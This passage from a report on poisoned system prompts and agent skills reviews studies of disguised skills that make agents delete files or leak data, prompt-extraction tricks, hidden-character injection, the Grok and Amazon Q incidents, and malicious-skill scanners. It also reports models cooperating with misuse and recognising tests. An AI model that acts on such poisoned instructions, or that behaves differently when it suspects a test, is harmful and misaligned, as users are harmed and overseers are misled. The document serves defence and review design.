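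PARASITE is therefore good evidence that a harmless-looking prompt can make a model get a chosen fact wrong, but much weaker evidence that it can make the model state a chosen falsehood. The lender example is still realistic, because an attacker can simply write a plain sentence praising the lender, and models routinely follow such sentences in system prompts. Anyone who reads the prompt can see that instruction, but it will probably work, whereas a hidden one may not.

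Pham and Le tested only single questions, so we can't tell from their study whether a pupil who asked "are you sure?" would get the right answer. They tested only in English and didn't ask people to try to spot the poisoned prompts. Their models were from 2023 and 2024, and models have become much more capable since then.

### Poisoned skills and newer agents

The most direct evidence on 2026 models concerns harmful actions rather than false answers. In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) altered skills so that an agent using them would also do something the user hadn't asked for. The five kinds of harm were disclosing data, tampering with a record, making an extra business submission, deleting a file, and switching off an audit log. All of them happened in isolated environments with made-up data.

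The researchers built each altered skill without seeing the tasks that they would later use to test it, much as a real attacker wouldn't know what a stranger would ask for. They then tested the skills on 90 tasks from two collections, using four combinations of agent software and model:

- Deep Agents with DeepSeek Pro
- Claude Code with Haiku 5.5
- Codex with GPT-6 Luna
- Antigravity with Gemini 3.8 Flash

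The agent got two fresh attempts at each task, and the attack counted as successful if the harm occurred in either. The attack succeeded in 69% to 96% of cases, depending on the combination and the collection. DeepSeek Pro was the most vulnerable in both collections. Allowing two attempts raises the rate, but people reuse skills many times, so a single-attempt rate would understate the risk.

In 41% to 89% of cases, the agent caused the harm and completed the user's task in the same run. A user who checked only the finished document or spreadsheet would have seen nothing wrong. Hao and colleagues also looked at skills that served several tasks. With every combination, at least half of the altered skills caused harm on every task they were tried on, so the attack didn't depend on a particular request. A poisoned system prompt persists in a similar way, except that here the user's requests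 changed completely.

Hao and colleagues then compared their disguised attack with two more obvious ones. One followed the Skill-Inject benchmark, an earlier test of malicious skills, and the other adapted an attack called SkillJect. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 because they had noticed that it often inspected unfamiliar code and refused to run anything unrelated to the task. They ran each attack 250 times across 25 tasks.

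| Attack on Sonnet 5.5 | Harm in at least one of two attempts | Runs in which the agent read the added code | Runs in which the agent voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillJect, adapted | 12.9% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Modelled on Skill-Inject | 44.7% | 51.6% | 50.4% |
| Disguised | 71.8% | 5.6% | 6.0% |

In one of the calendar tasks, the agent created the event, read a supposed maintenance script that would have deleted an unrelated file, and refused to run it. When the same deletion was built into a tool that checked the date and time zone, the agent used the tool without reading its code or raising any concern, and the tool deleted the file.

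The low figure for SkillJect probably overstates the agent's vigilance. In some runs the attack failed because the agent could do the job without the altered skill and never used it. Hao and colleagues also gave SkillJect fewer chances to improve from feedback than its designers had. Even so, the agent was much more suspicious of one attack than the other, which supports the idea that a current model can reject an obvious attack and miss a subtle one with the same result. An operator who relies on the agent to notice attacks will be safest against the clumsiest attackers, and needs separate limits on what the agent can access.

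However, these attacks involved code as well as wording. An agent can read a script and see that it deletes a file, but it has no comparable way to check a sentence that makes it slightly too favorable about a loan.

### What developers' own tests cover

With each major model, developers publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and its behavior in safety tests. Some of these tests use a system prompt that asks for something harmful, which is similar to a model loading a poisoned prompt.

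Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, reports that the model improved on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in most measures of good behaviour, including resistance to misuse, but became slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. One model isn't enough to establish a trend, but this result shows that a new model can be safer overall and still slightly worse on the measure most relevant to poisoned prompts.

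Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows a similar split. It describes the model as Anthropic's most robust so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection, but also reports that the model cooperated with human misuse, and accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Progress against injection is little evidence of progress against poisoned prompts, which already have the school's authority and can easily include a sentence claiming that the school has approved everything in them.

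Models do seem to resist blatant misinformation. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 would run an influence campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused. A version trained to be helpful without refusing fell well short of the ability needed to run one. By September, the equivalent version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and the model came close to the maximum score. If this ability keeps growing, refusal will become the main thing preventing such a campaign.

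Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which other AI models put the new model through many invented situations and grade what it does. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model near-perfect scores of about 1.05 for cooperating with misuse and 1.03 for complying with deception, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. But a model presumably counts as complying with deception only if it was asked to deceive. A PARASITE prompt asks for accurate, concise answers, so a model could get a perfect score on this measure and still get Doppler's nationality wrong.

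Anthropic reports cooperation with misuse and misleading users under separate headings, and a poisoned prompt could involve both. Someone who wants to know how a model would treat the lender prompt would have to check both results, and might still not find a similar situation. Companies have legitimate reasons to tell a model to recommend their own products or avoid certain subjects. A model that always refused these instructions would be of little use to them, so developers can't train it to treat all commercial bias in a system prompt as an attack.

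Another weakness of the audits is that the model may recognise them as tests. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, the model said much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, and its internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. Still, an obviously harmful system prompt is probably easier to recognise as a test than a tutoring prompt with one slanted sentence, which looks like ordinary work.

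Newer models thus seem better at resisting blatant harm than subtle harm. The evidence for this is good for actions but mostly indirect for misinformation. However, a model might still follow an instruction whose effects any user would notice. For example, a tutor might not refuse an instruction to get every mathematics problem wrong, because a teacher might honestly want wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz. Models seem to resist requests that they recognise as harmful, and many instructions that would ruin a tutor don't look harmful to them. A school that moves its tutor to a newer model therefore can't assume that a poisoned prompt will stop working.

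## Deciding what to publish

Newer models may still follow a poisoned prompt, so people have to catch it. Outsiders can help only if the prompt's text is public, which also lets attackers read it.

Anyone can already read a prompt on a public hub, so the people who load it have no secret to protect. A school that edits that prompt for its own tutor, or a city office that writes one from scratch, can keep the text secret or publish it in full. Mushkani describes a middle option called staged disclosure. The public sees who wrote a prompt, its licence, its change log and any vetoes or withdrawals, but only authorised reviewers see the text, unless the institution releases a redacted version.

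### The case for secrecy

Someone who can read a system prompt can look for its exceptions. If the tutor's prompt allows full solutions for teachers who are preparing an answer key, a pupil who has read that line can pretend to be one of those teachers. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for a model that gives more detailed answers in an educational context, because an attacker who knows the condition can write a request that meets it. An attacker who hasn't seen the prompt has to guess, and every wrong guess leaves a message in the log.

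An attacker with the exact text can also set up a private copy of the tutor on the same model and practise with thousands of messages. The school would see only the one that worked.

Prompts may also reveal how an organisation operates. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a widely used list of security risks for software built on language models, gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt states the daily transaction limit and the maximum loan. A prompt might also name the type of database behind a tool, which would help an attacker choose what to try on it. If a city office uses a model to sort service requests, residents who know the criteria could word their requests to jump the queue. Mushkani discusses this kind of gaming as an objection to his own proposal.

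Keeping a prompt private is also easier to reverse than publishing it, because the school can publish it later but can't recall copies that strangers have already made.

### How often hidden prompts leak

The usual reply is that hidden prompts leak. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. The prompt told each model never to reveal the code. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing it, and 296 models did at least once. The researchers had discarded 17 of the other 67 and still listed 50 as pending, so those models didn't necessarily resist.

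A model counted as broken if it leaked the code once, so the result shows how many models a persistent attacker can break, not how often an attempt succeeds. The code was also a meaningless string, and a model might guard a real password either more or less carefully. Across all the models, including four newer ones, the researchers obtained the code 300 times, and 170 of these successes involved switching to a language other than English. A school that tests its tutor only in English could easily overestimate how secure it is.

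Serpa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people make by adding their own instructions to ChatGPT. The study found that 92.2% were vulnerable to having those instructions extracted.

Zheng and colleagues report recovering whole prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested, with up to 20 attempts per model. They mostly had no original prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different methods produced similar text. A model could pass by making up the same plausible instructions each time. About a quarter of the models named the wrong developer, which is a reason for some caution about their other disclosures. The evidence is better for Claude Code, where the extracted prompt of one internal assistant closely matched a version that others had recovered from the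 program's files.

In a controlled test on four leading models, telling the model to keep its prompt confidential reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, and an instruction that also described the types of attack reduced it by 18.4%. Extracting the prompt from closed commercial models took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation. An attacker who has to extract the prompt first may therefore leave only about five extra messages in the school's log.

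Prompts also leak through software bugs. Open WebUI, a program for running a chat service on one's own server, sent the administrator's system prompts to ordinary users when they logged in, according to OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026). Leaked prompts then spread through public repositories. Serpa and colleagues point to GitHub collections of prompts extracted from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, with over 137,000 stars.

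### Whether knowing the prompt helps an attacker

Publishing a system prompt may still help attackers, since many won't bother to extract it themselves. Researchers could measure how much this matters by running the same attacks on the same tutor and giving only half of the attackers its system prompt. No such comparison has come to light, so the main argument for secrecy is plausible but untested.

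The closest studies test the effect of other kinds of knowledge. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found that knowing the names of the user and the model raised attack success by 4.1% (probably percentage points, on a baseline of 12.69%), while wrong guesses slightly lowered it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attacks were stronger when the attacker could see the defending model's reasoning. Both results are what supporters of secrecy would expect. But an attacker learns much less from a name than from a prompt, and visible reasoning shows how the model is reacting to the attack in progress, which a prompt can't do.

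OWASP accepts that disclosing a system prompt can help an attacker, but still advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control. It notes in its 2025 entry that attackers can work out many of the rules just by using the application. The bank in OWASP's example should enforce the transaction limit in its own software, which would refuse an excessive payment even if the chatbot had approved it. An attacker would then gain very little by reading the limit.

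OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else that software gives the model but doesn't show the user. Developers should assume that attackers can discover all of it. The entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, since attackers who know the model's rules and tools can write more precise injections and choose which tools to target. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* explains that the severity is informational if the prompt has no secrets or security logic, and critical if the prompt contains passwords or the application relies on its secrecy to enforce permissions.

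The Open WebUI advisory cites OWASP's 2025 entry but treats the disclosure itself as a breach of confidentiality and rates its severity 6.5 out of 10.

OWASP's advice also doesn't settle whether to publish prompts. A school could move every important rule into separate software, as OWASP recommends, and still keep its prompts private. The argument for publishing them is that readers might catch something the school missed.

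### The two changes to Grok's prompt

The clearest example of readers doing this involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, several users of Musk's social network X read its system prompt, which xAI had left open to users, and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

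The instruction's effect resembled conditional poisoning, whatever the employee intended, because it changed only answers about misinformation. Readers could find the instruction because the prompt stated it plainly.

Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should" and said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts open. His view on openness was reasonable, but he judged the system too favorably, since one employee had been able to change a live prompt without anyone's approval.

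It happened again three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions one about how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and another about a baseball player's salary.

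xAI's statement, which VentureBeat quotes, said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that whoever made it had got round the company's review process. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they had done it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

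The promise to start publishing suggests that outsiders couldn't track this bot's prompt before. People noticed the change because the answers were absurd, and the bot returned to normal after a few hours. If the same instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed, and they would have struggled to show that the prompt was the cause.

heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the versions that xAI then published as mostly technical instructions for handling requests, with no evidence of an attempt to influence content. This is reassuring about those versions. For later ones, the value of the GitHub page depends on whether xAI updates it every time the running prompt changes.

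Openness didn't prevent the February change, but it probably helped to end it sooner. Grok also has a large audience, and some of its users are eager to expose mistakes by Musk's company. A school's tutoring prompt may have no outside readers, just as most ClawHub listings have no stars or comments. Even attentive readers would probably miss poison hidden as well as Pham and Le's.

### What a published prompt leaves out

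The school's published template shows the blanks but not the text that fills them, so an instruction injected into that text never appears in the public file. The software may also add tool descriptions and search results, and the model provider may add its own instructions. Mushkani therefore recommends recording the model version and any provider instructions alongside the prompt.

A reader also can't confirm that the published version is the one running. A company could publish one file and run another, by mistake or on purpose, and its GitHub page wouldn't show the difference. A digital signature or a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) can show that nobody has altered the file since its release, but not that the tutor loaded it.

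A chatbot's answers about its own instructions are weak evidence, because it can invent them or repeat an account from the news. Engadget reports that Grok said no when CNBC asked whether its makers had programmed it to promote the claim about South Africa. According to VentureBeat, Grok also told a user that a rogue employee had changed its prompts.

An outsider could instead extract the running prompt and compare it with the published one. This would probably reveal a completely different prompt but could easily miss a small change. When Zheng and colleagues compared the two for Claude Code, the extracted text scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning even though its wording differed from the original. Adding one sentence to a long prompt might barely lower such a score, and the outsider couldn't tell whether the difference came from the prompt or from the extraction.

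A better check needs the operator's cooperation. Prompt Commons would keep logs that link each answer to the exact prompt version that produced it. An independent auditor could compare those logs and the filled-in text with the public file. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but that is easier than trusting the school.

### What staged disclosure gives up

Under staged disclosure, a public change log in February 2025 would have shown that someone had edited Grok's prompt, and perhaps the reason they gave. Only an authorised reviewer could have seen that the edit told Grok to ignore certain sources, and according to Babuschkin, the employee who made the edit hadn't asked anyone to review it.

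The log is more useful when people have already noticed something odd. If parents find that the tutor started recommending a lender on Tuesday, they can see that someone changed its prompt on Monday and demand an explanation. But the log has to record every change to the running prompt, including changes that bypass review, as the May change did.

Much also depends on who the authorised reviewers are. If they all work for the school, the public still has to trust the school. In the strictest form of Prompt Commons, community organisations can veto a prompt. Letting these organisations read the restricted text would open it to reviewers who have their own reasons to object.

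Mushkani suggests encrypting the restricted text and storing it under a public version number, and checking each prompt for anything that needs redaction before a maintainer merges it. When a contributor withdraws a prompt, future releases leave it out and a public marker records the withdrawal, though copies elsewhere may survive. He calls staged disclosure a choice that an institution has to justify and audit, and doesn't claim that it guarantees security.

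### Choosing line by line

A prompt can contain both lines that are safe to publish and lines that aren't. This table's advice on security rules, tools and credentials follows from OWASP's guidance, while its advice on task wording is a judgement based largely on the Grok cases.

| Content | What to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task wording, such as the tutor's role and teaching style | The full text | Readers can spot a slanted instruction, and an attacker gains little |
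| Security rules | The full text if separate software enforces the rule; otherwise a summary, until it does | A rule that exists only in the prompt is easier to get round once an attacker has read its exceptions |
| Tool descriptions | What each tool can do, without internal addresses or permission details | Users need to know what an agent can do, but the details give attackers targets |
| Personal data | Nothing; remove it before the prompt enters the repository | Later deletion doesn't reach old versions or other people's copies |
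| Credentials, such as passwords and API keys | Nothing; keep them out of private prompts too | Anyone who extracts the prompt can use them |
| Authorship and change log | All of it, with pseudonyms for contributors who need them | Users can connect a change in the answers with a change in the prompt |

A versioned repository keeps old text, so deleting a password in a new commit leaves it readable in earlier ones. It is safest to assume that someone has copied the password and to replace it at once.

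The hardest decision is whether to publish security rules. A school's instruction to give pupils a hint before an answer can exist only as wording in the prompt, because a separate program could not easily enforce it. If a pupil gets round it, the only harm is that the prompt has helped finish one homework exercise, so the school can reasonably publish the rule. But the school should enforce a rule about who may see pupils' records through the permissions on the records themselves, and then the prompt hardly needs to mention it.

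Mushkani proposes to settle the wider dispute by testing whether staged disclosure makes prompts easier to audit than ad hoc secrecy does, without letting more attacks succeed. If openness measurably increased successful attacks or other harm under comparable controls, he would restrict disclosure further but keep the version records and review procedures.

As he describes it, the test could show that staged disclosure is safe without testing full publication, so it would need another group of attackers who can read the whole prompt. It should also measure how much poison outside readers catch, because that is the main benefit of openness, and counting successful attacks would measure only the harm. Researchers could plant harmless but slanted sentences in some of the prompts and record how many of those sentences readers report, and how quickly.

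## Reviewing contributions before they are accepted

Most shared prompts have no outside readers who would report a slanted sentence after release, so the maintainers who merge a change may be the only people who check it. How much they catch depends on the repository's rules as well as their own care.

### Who can propose, merge and block

Mushkani describes three governance states for Prompt Commons, each as a set of rules that ordinary repository software can enforce.

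| State | Who may propose | Who merges | What blocks a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone with an authenticated account | Maintainers, after a light check | Spam or unsafe content |
| Curated | As in the open state | A maintainer, after a full review | Also missing provenance fields, a failed checklist item, or too few prompts from some groups or places |
| Veto-enabled | As in the open state | As in the curated state | Also a veto from a designated organisation, until a time-limited review ends in a logged decision to accept, modify or reject the prompt |

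In an open repository, maintainers would probably remove a prompt that told the tutor to insult pupils, and the commit would show the account that submitted it. But the maintainers would have no particular duty to look for the sentence about the lender.

In the curated state, someone has that duty. The pilot's checklist required a place tag, a licence, a stated value, accessibility tags where relevant and, for prompts used in public deliberation, at least one counter-prompt. It also limited length and prohibited personal data. Hardly any of these requirements are security checks, but the stated value helps a reviewer spot text that doesn't belong, such as praise for a lender in a prompt that claims to promote patient mathematics teaching.

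A veto gives people who might be harmed a say in the review. A debt-advice charity would probably read the lender sentence more suspiciously than a mathematics teacher would. But an organisation can veto only what it notices, and a prompt like Pham and Le's contains nothing to object to. None of these rules stops a thief who can write to the repository without opening a pull request.

Mushkani compared how quickly the three states would deal with invented incidents. He didn't measure how many poisoned prompts each would keep out.

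### When one group controls the review

A well-funded group could supply most of the contributors and maintainers and then publish its own prompts in the community's name. For instance, the lender could pay people to contribute good prompts for a year, until they earned the right to merge changes and could approve the sentence themselves.

Mushkani would respond with quotas for each group and neighbourhood, rotating maintainer seats, and published statistics on who takes part. He would also let neighbourhoods keep their own repositories that feed a citywide one, so that nobody could capture the whole system at once. These measures would make capture slower and easier to detect. However, contributors declare their own affiliation, so a quota works only if someone checks those declarations. Rotation limits how long an attacker can hold a seat, but it also gives more people the power to merge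 changes. The veto is the better safeguard because it lets an outside organisation stop a release that every maintainer has approved.

An organisation could also misuse its veto, perhaps to delay a rival's prompt. To guard against this, Mushkani proposes the time limit, the public log, an appeal with a target of 72 hours, and sanctions that range from minor corrections to temporary suspension. Whether these are enough depends on who makes the final decision. If the maintainers decide, a captured group of maintainers can log the veto, wait out the time limit, and release the prompt anyway. If the vetoing organisation has to agree, it can block the prompt forever. A panel on which neither side has a majority seems the least bad choice.

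A correction to a harmful prompt is also a release, so someone could veto it and leave the harmful version in use. The rules should let maintainers go back to the last safe version while the dispute continues.

Frequent vetoes might also lead authors to write prompts that are too cautious to be useful. Mushkani accepts this risk and suggests a clearly labelled "decisiveness mode" for urgent tasks.

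### Identity and permissions

A review should start by checking who can change the repository, because an attacker with direct access can bypass the other checks. An attacker did this in July 2025 to the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to the VS Code editor.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built the extension from its public source code using a service called CodeBuild. The CodeBuild configuration contained a GitHub token, a secret code that gives software access to a repository, and this token had broader permissions than it should have. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used the token to commit malicious code, which the release process automatically included in version 1.84.0. On this account, the attacker didn't have to trick a reviewer into approving the code.

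AWS discovered the problem with the token while investigating a flaw in CodeBuild. As AWS (2025) explained in a companion bulletin, researchers had shown that an outsider could extract the repository's token from the build machine's memory by opening a pull request that CodeBuild ran automatically. The outsider could therefore gain control of the repository without anyone accepting the pull request.

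AWS describes the injected material as code. According to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the code ran when the extension started and was meant to call the Q Developer command-line program. That program takes instructions in ordinary language, so the code was a way to deliver a malicious prompt to the assistant.

The call failed because the code contained a syntax error, and AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0, released a clean version and told customers to remove the old one. No check had stopped the code, and users escaped harm because of the attacker's mistake. Anyone who had tested the new code before release would probably have noticed that it didn't work, which suggests that nobody had.

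To make such an attack harder, a repository should give the accounts that build and test prompts read-only access. It should reject any change to the main copy that another person hasn't approved, even one from an automated account or a senior maintainer. A person should also confirm each release. In January 2026, after researchers demonstrated a problem with its rules for who could start builds, AWS (2026) audited all its open-source repositories and advised customers to let only listed identities trigger a build.

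### Metadata and the previous version

Once an authorized contributor has proposed a change through the approved channel, the repository can automatically reject it if required metadata is missing. Besides the fields that Prompt Commons requires, a repository should ask for the origin of any copied text and a list of the tools, permissions and web addresses that the prompt needs. An attacker can lie in these fields, but the reviewer can compare the entries with the prompt.

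The reviewer then compares the new version with the previous one or, if the prompt is a copy, with the original. The comparison must use the raw text because a formatted web page hides HTML comments, while a model that receives the file receives the comments too. Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, can also carry text to the model. Homoglyphs, which are letters that look alike, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", can hide a word from a scanner that searches for it.

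AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) confirms that invisible characters could sometimes hide commands in a file that a user asked Amazon Q to open. AWS now requires the user's confirmation before the assistant runs the commands involved. Requiring confirmation wouldn't help against a hidden sentence that only changes what the tutor says.

A simple program can mark every invisible character in a change and show its code number. A repository can also keep a list of permitted characters for each language and reject any others unless the contributor explains them. Allowing only plain English letters would be too strict, since French needs accents and Persian uses a zero-width character in ordinary spelling.

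Hiding text also makes an attack less reliable. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated malicious skills and tested each one on a real coding agent. Among attacks that relied on wording alone, 62.5% of those hidden in comments, invisible characters or lookalike letters passed the test, compared with 89.7% of those in which the skill's whole stated purpose was a disguise. A character check is therefore easy to run and worth having, but it catches the attacks least likely to work.

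### Text, settings and scripts

A repository should keep a prompt's wording, settings and scripts in separate files, so that nobody can hide a new server address in a pull request labelled as a spelling correction. A teacher can judge the tutor's wording but may not recognise a dangerous setting, as AgentSmith showed. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described a flaw that could let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically once a user opened the project and agreed to trust it. Someone who can read code should review changes to settings and scripts.

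The reviewer also has to read a skill's scripts alongside its instructions. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing slides that tells the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sends the user's presentation to a stranger's server. Someone who read only the instructions could easily approve the skill because backing up a file is sensible, and so could someone who read only the script, because plenty of legitimate scripts upload files.

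### Scanners that match patterns

Public registries receive far more skills than people can read, so they rely on automated scanners. The simplest scanners search for known warning signs, such as a command that downloads and runs a program.

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version with five checks. It counts dangerous keywords and looks for text with the statistical properties of encrypted data. It traces data from sources such as password files to outgoing connections, looks for unusual combinations of code libraries, and compares what a skill claims to do with what its code does. These checks produce a score from 0 to 100, and 25 or more raises an alarm.

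The researchers tested SkillsMetric on 2,000 real skills that they treated as benign and 266 malicious samples covering 16 types of attack. They made most of the malicious samples by inserting an attack into a real skill. SkillsMetric caught 62.4% of the malicious samples, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 96 of the benign skills, or 4.8%. The paper's cross-validated figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so the true rate is unclear.

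The scanner caught 93% of the attacks that sent data to an outsider but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files. Code that deletes a project folder looks much like code that tidies one up. The scanner also caught 5 of the 12 prompt injections, but only because those 5 contained blocks of code. These groups are small. Chen and colleagues also chose the weight of each check partly by looking at its results on their malicious samples, so the scanner might do worse on new attacks.

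They also ran it on the instruction files of 138,133 real skills, and it flagged 1.75%. Most of the highest-scoring skills they examined were legitimate security tools, which contain the same commands that attackers use.

### Scanners that ask a model

A language model can assess whether an action makes sense for the task, which a list of keywords can't. MalSkillBench allows a direct comparison of the two methods. Guo and colleagues ran nine scanners, in twelve configurations, on 3,944 malicious skills and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which served as benign examples. They generated and tested 3,214 of the malicious skills themselves, found 703 on ClawHub, and took 27 from the scanners' own test files. The table shows six of the configurations.

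| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus programs | 21.6% | 0.1% |

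Adding a model to Cisco's scanner more than doubled the share of attacks it caught, but almost quadrupled its false alarms. Many legitimate skills install programs or request access keys, and a highly sensitive model also flags those.

AI-Infra-Guard caught 99% of attacks that used code but only 74.8% of those that relied on wording. On skills that put biased or false content into answers, the category closest to the lender prompt, it caught 35.8%, and Cisco's model-based scanner caught 32.1%. Sentry's full scanner caught more than 91% in every category. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector collapses on wording attacks, but in the paper's results this is true only of the runners-up, not of Sentry.

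Even Sentry's result may overstate its performance. Guo and colleagues used a language model to confirm the wording attacks, and a skill could enter the benchmark because the agent had recognised and refused the attack. At least one model could therefore already detect some of the attacks. A subtle sentence about a lender could be harder to catch.

Testing only on real attacks can also give misleading results. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills from ClawHub, four times its rate on the whole benchmark, because 86.6% of those skills delivered conventional malware. Two accounts had published 81% of them. A vendor's advertised success against real malicious skills may therefore reflect how well its product handles one or two campaigns.

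Detectors designed for prompt injection did badly on skills. One, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the benchmark, including all 4,000 benign ones, perhaps because every skill consists of instructions to a model. Guo and colleagues also tried pairing these detectors with scanners for malicious software packages. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs that caught nearly all attacks usually flagged most of the benign skills too. When both tools had to agree, most pairs missed most attacks.

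### Program analysis

Zhao and colleagues' method uses a model to translate a skill and fixed rules for most of the judgement. The model turns each step of the instructions into operations from a short list, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. Software then links these operations to the ones in the scripts, producing a single map of how data moves through the skill.

The software records how sensitive each piece of data is, how trustworthy its source is, and what kinds of operation produced it. A rule raises an alarm when, for example, sensitive data reaches an outgoing connection. In the slide-editing skill, the map would run from the user's presentation through the backup instruction and the script to the stranger's server.

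In a test on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, the method caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones across five language models, with a precision of 80.2%. Its average accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the benign ones. The models also correctly translated at least 92.5% of 400 sampled instruction steps.

The main advantage of Zhao and colleagues' method is that it depends less on the choice of model than AI-Infra-Guard does. The two did about equally well with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, but with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, Zhao and colleagues' method caught 95.7% of the malicious skills, while AI-Infra-Guard caught only 61.5%.

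The analysis can miss operations that aren't on the list and sensitive files with uninformative names. It also discards steps without security-relevant operations, including directions about how to phrase an answer. An instruction to praise a lender doesn't involve reading files or sending data, so the scanner would presumably discard it before applying any rules. Maintainers worried about misinformation therefore need a model or a person to read the wording, however good their program analysis is.

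### How many alarms are real

A scanner that tests well can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are rare. The earlier search of 98,380 skills confirmed 157 as malicious. At that rate, 10,000 submissions would contain about 16 malicious ones.

A scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones would catch about 14 of the 16 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 499 of the other 9,984. Someone would have to check roughly 514 alarms, of which about one in 36 would be real. At five minutes each, that would take about 43 hours.

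The table repeats the calculation with rates from the three studies.

| Scanner | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Alarms in 10,000 submissions | Real ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 90% | 5% | 514 | 14 |
| Sentry, full | 98.4% | 23.4% | about 2,350 | 16 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 95.2% | about 24% | about 2,410 | 15 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | about 1,560 | 14 |
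| SkillsMetric | 62.4% | 4.8% | about 490 | 10 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | about 210 | 5 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 13 | 3 |

The scanners that find nearly every malicious skill would flag almost a quarter of all submissions. VirusTotal's alerts would be far more likely to be correct, but it would miss 13 of the 16 malicious skills.

These figures probably overstate the false alarms in practice. When Zhao and colleagues ran their method on 66,157 skills from ClawHub in April 2026, it flagged 2,473, and they confirmed 627 of these as malicious after running and reading them. About one alarm in four was real, compared with the one in 160 expected from the table. At most 2.8% of the benign skills set off an alarm, compared with 24% in the benchmark, which suggests the benchmark's benign skills looked unusually suspicious.

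However, two publishers were responsible for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. Without them, only 75 of the remaining 1,921 alarms would have been real, or about one in 26. When a registry bans a prolific attacker, its scanner's alarms become less reliable, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

The figure of 157 is also a minimum. If the thousands of skills with dormant triggers in that earlier search were malware, about 4% of submissions would be malicious. The assumed scanner would then raise 840 alarms, and 360 of them would be real. So 3% or 43% of the same scanner's alarms could be real, depending on what share of submissions is malicious, which nobody knows.

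Chen and colleagues suggest running a fast pattern scanner first and having a model examine only the skills the scanner flags, which they estimate would cost about a fiftieth as much as having a model read everything. But the model would never examine the attacks the scanner missed, which in their own test included every attack that destroyed files. A school that receives a few pull requests a week can instead have a model and a person read every change, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check.

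### A second reviewer

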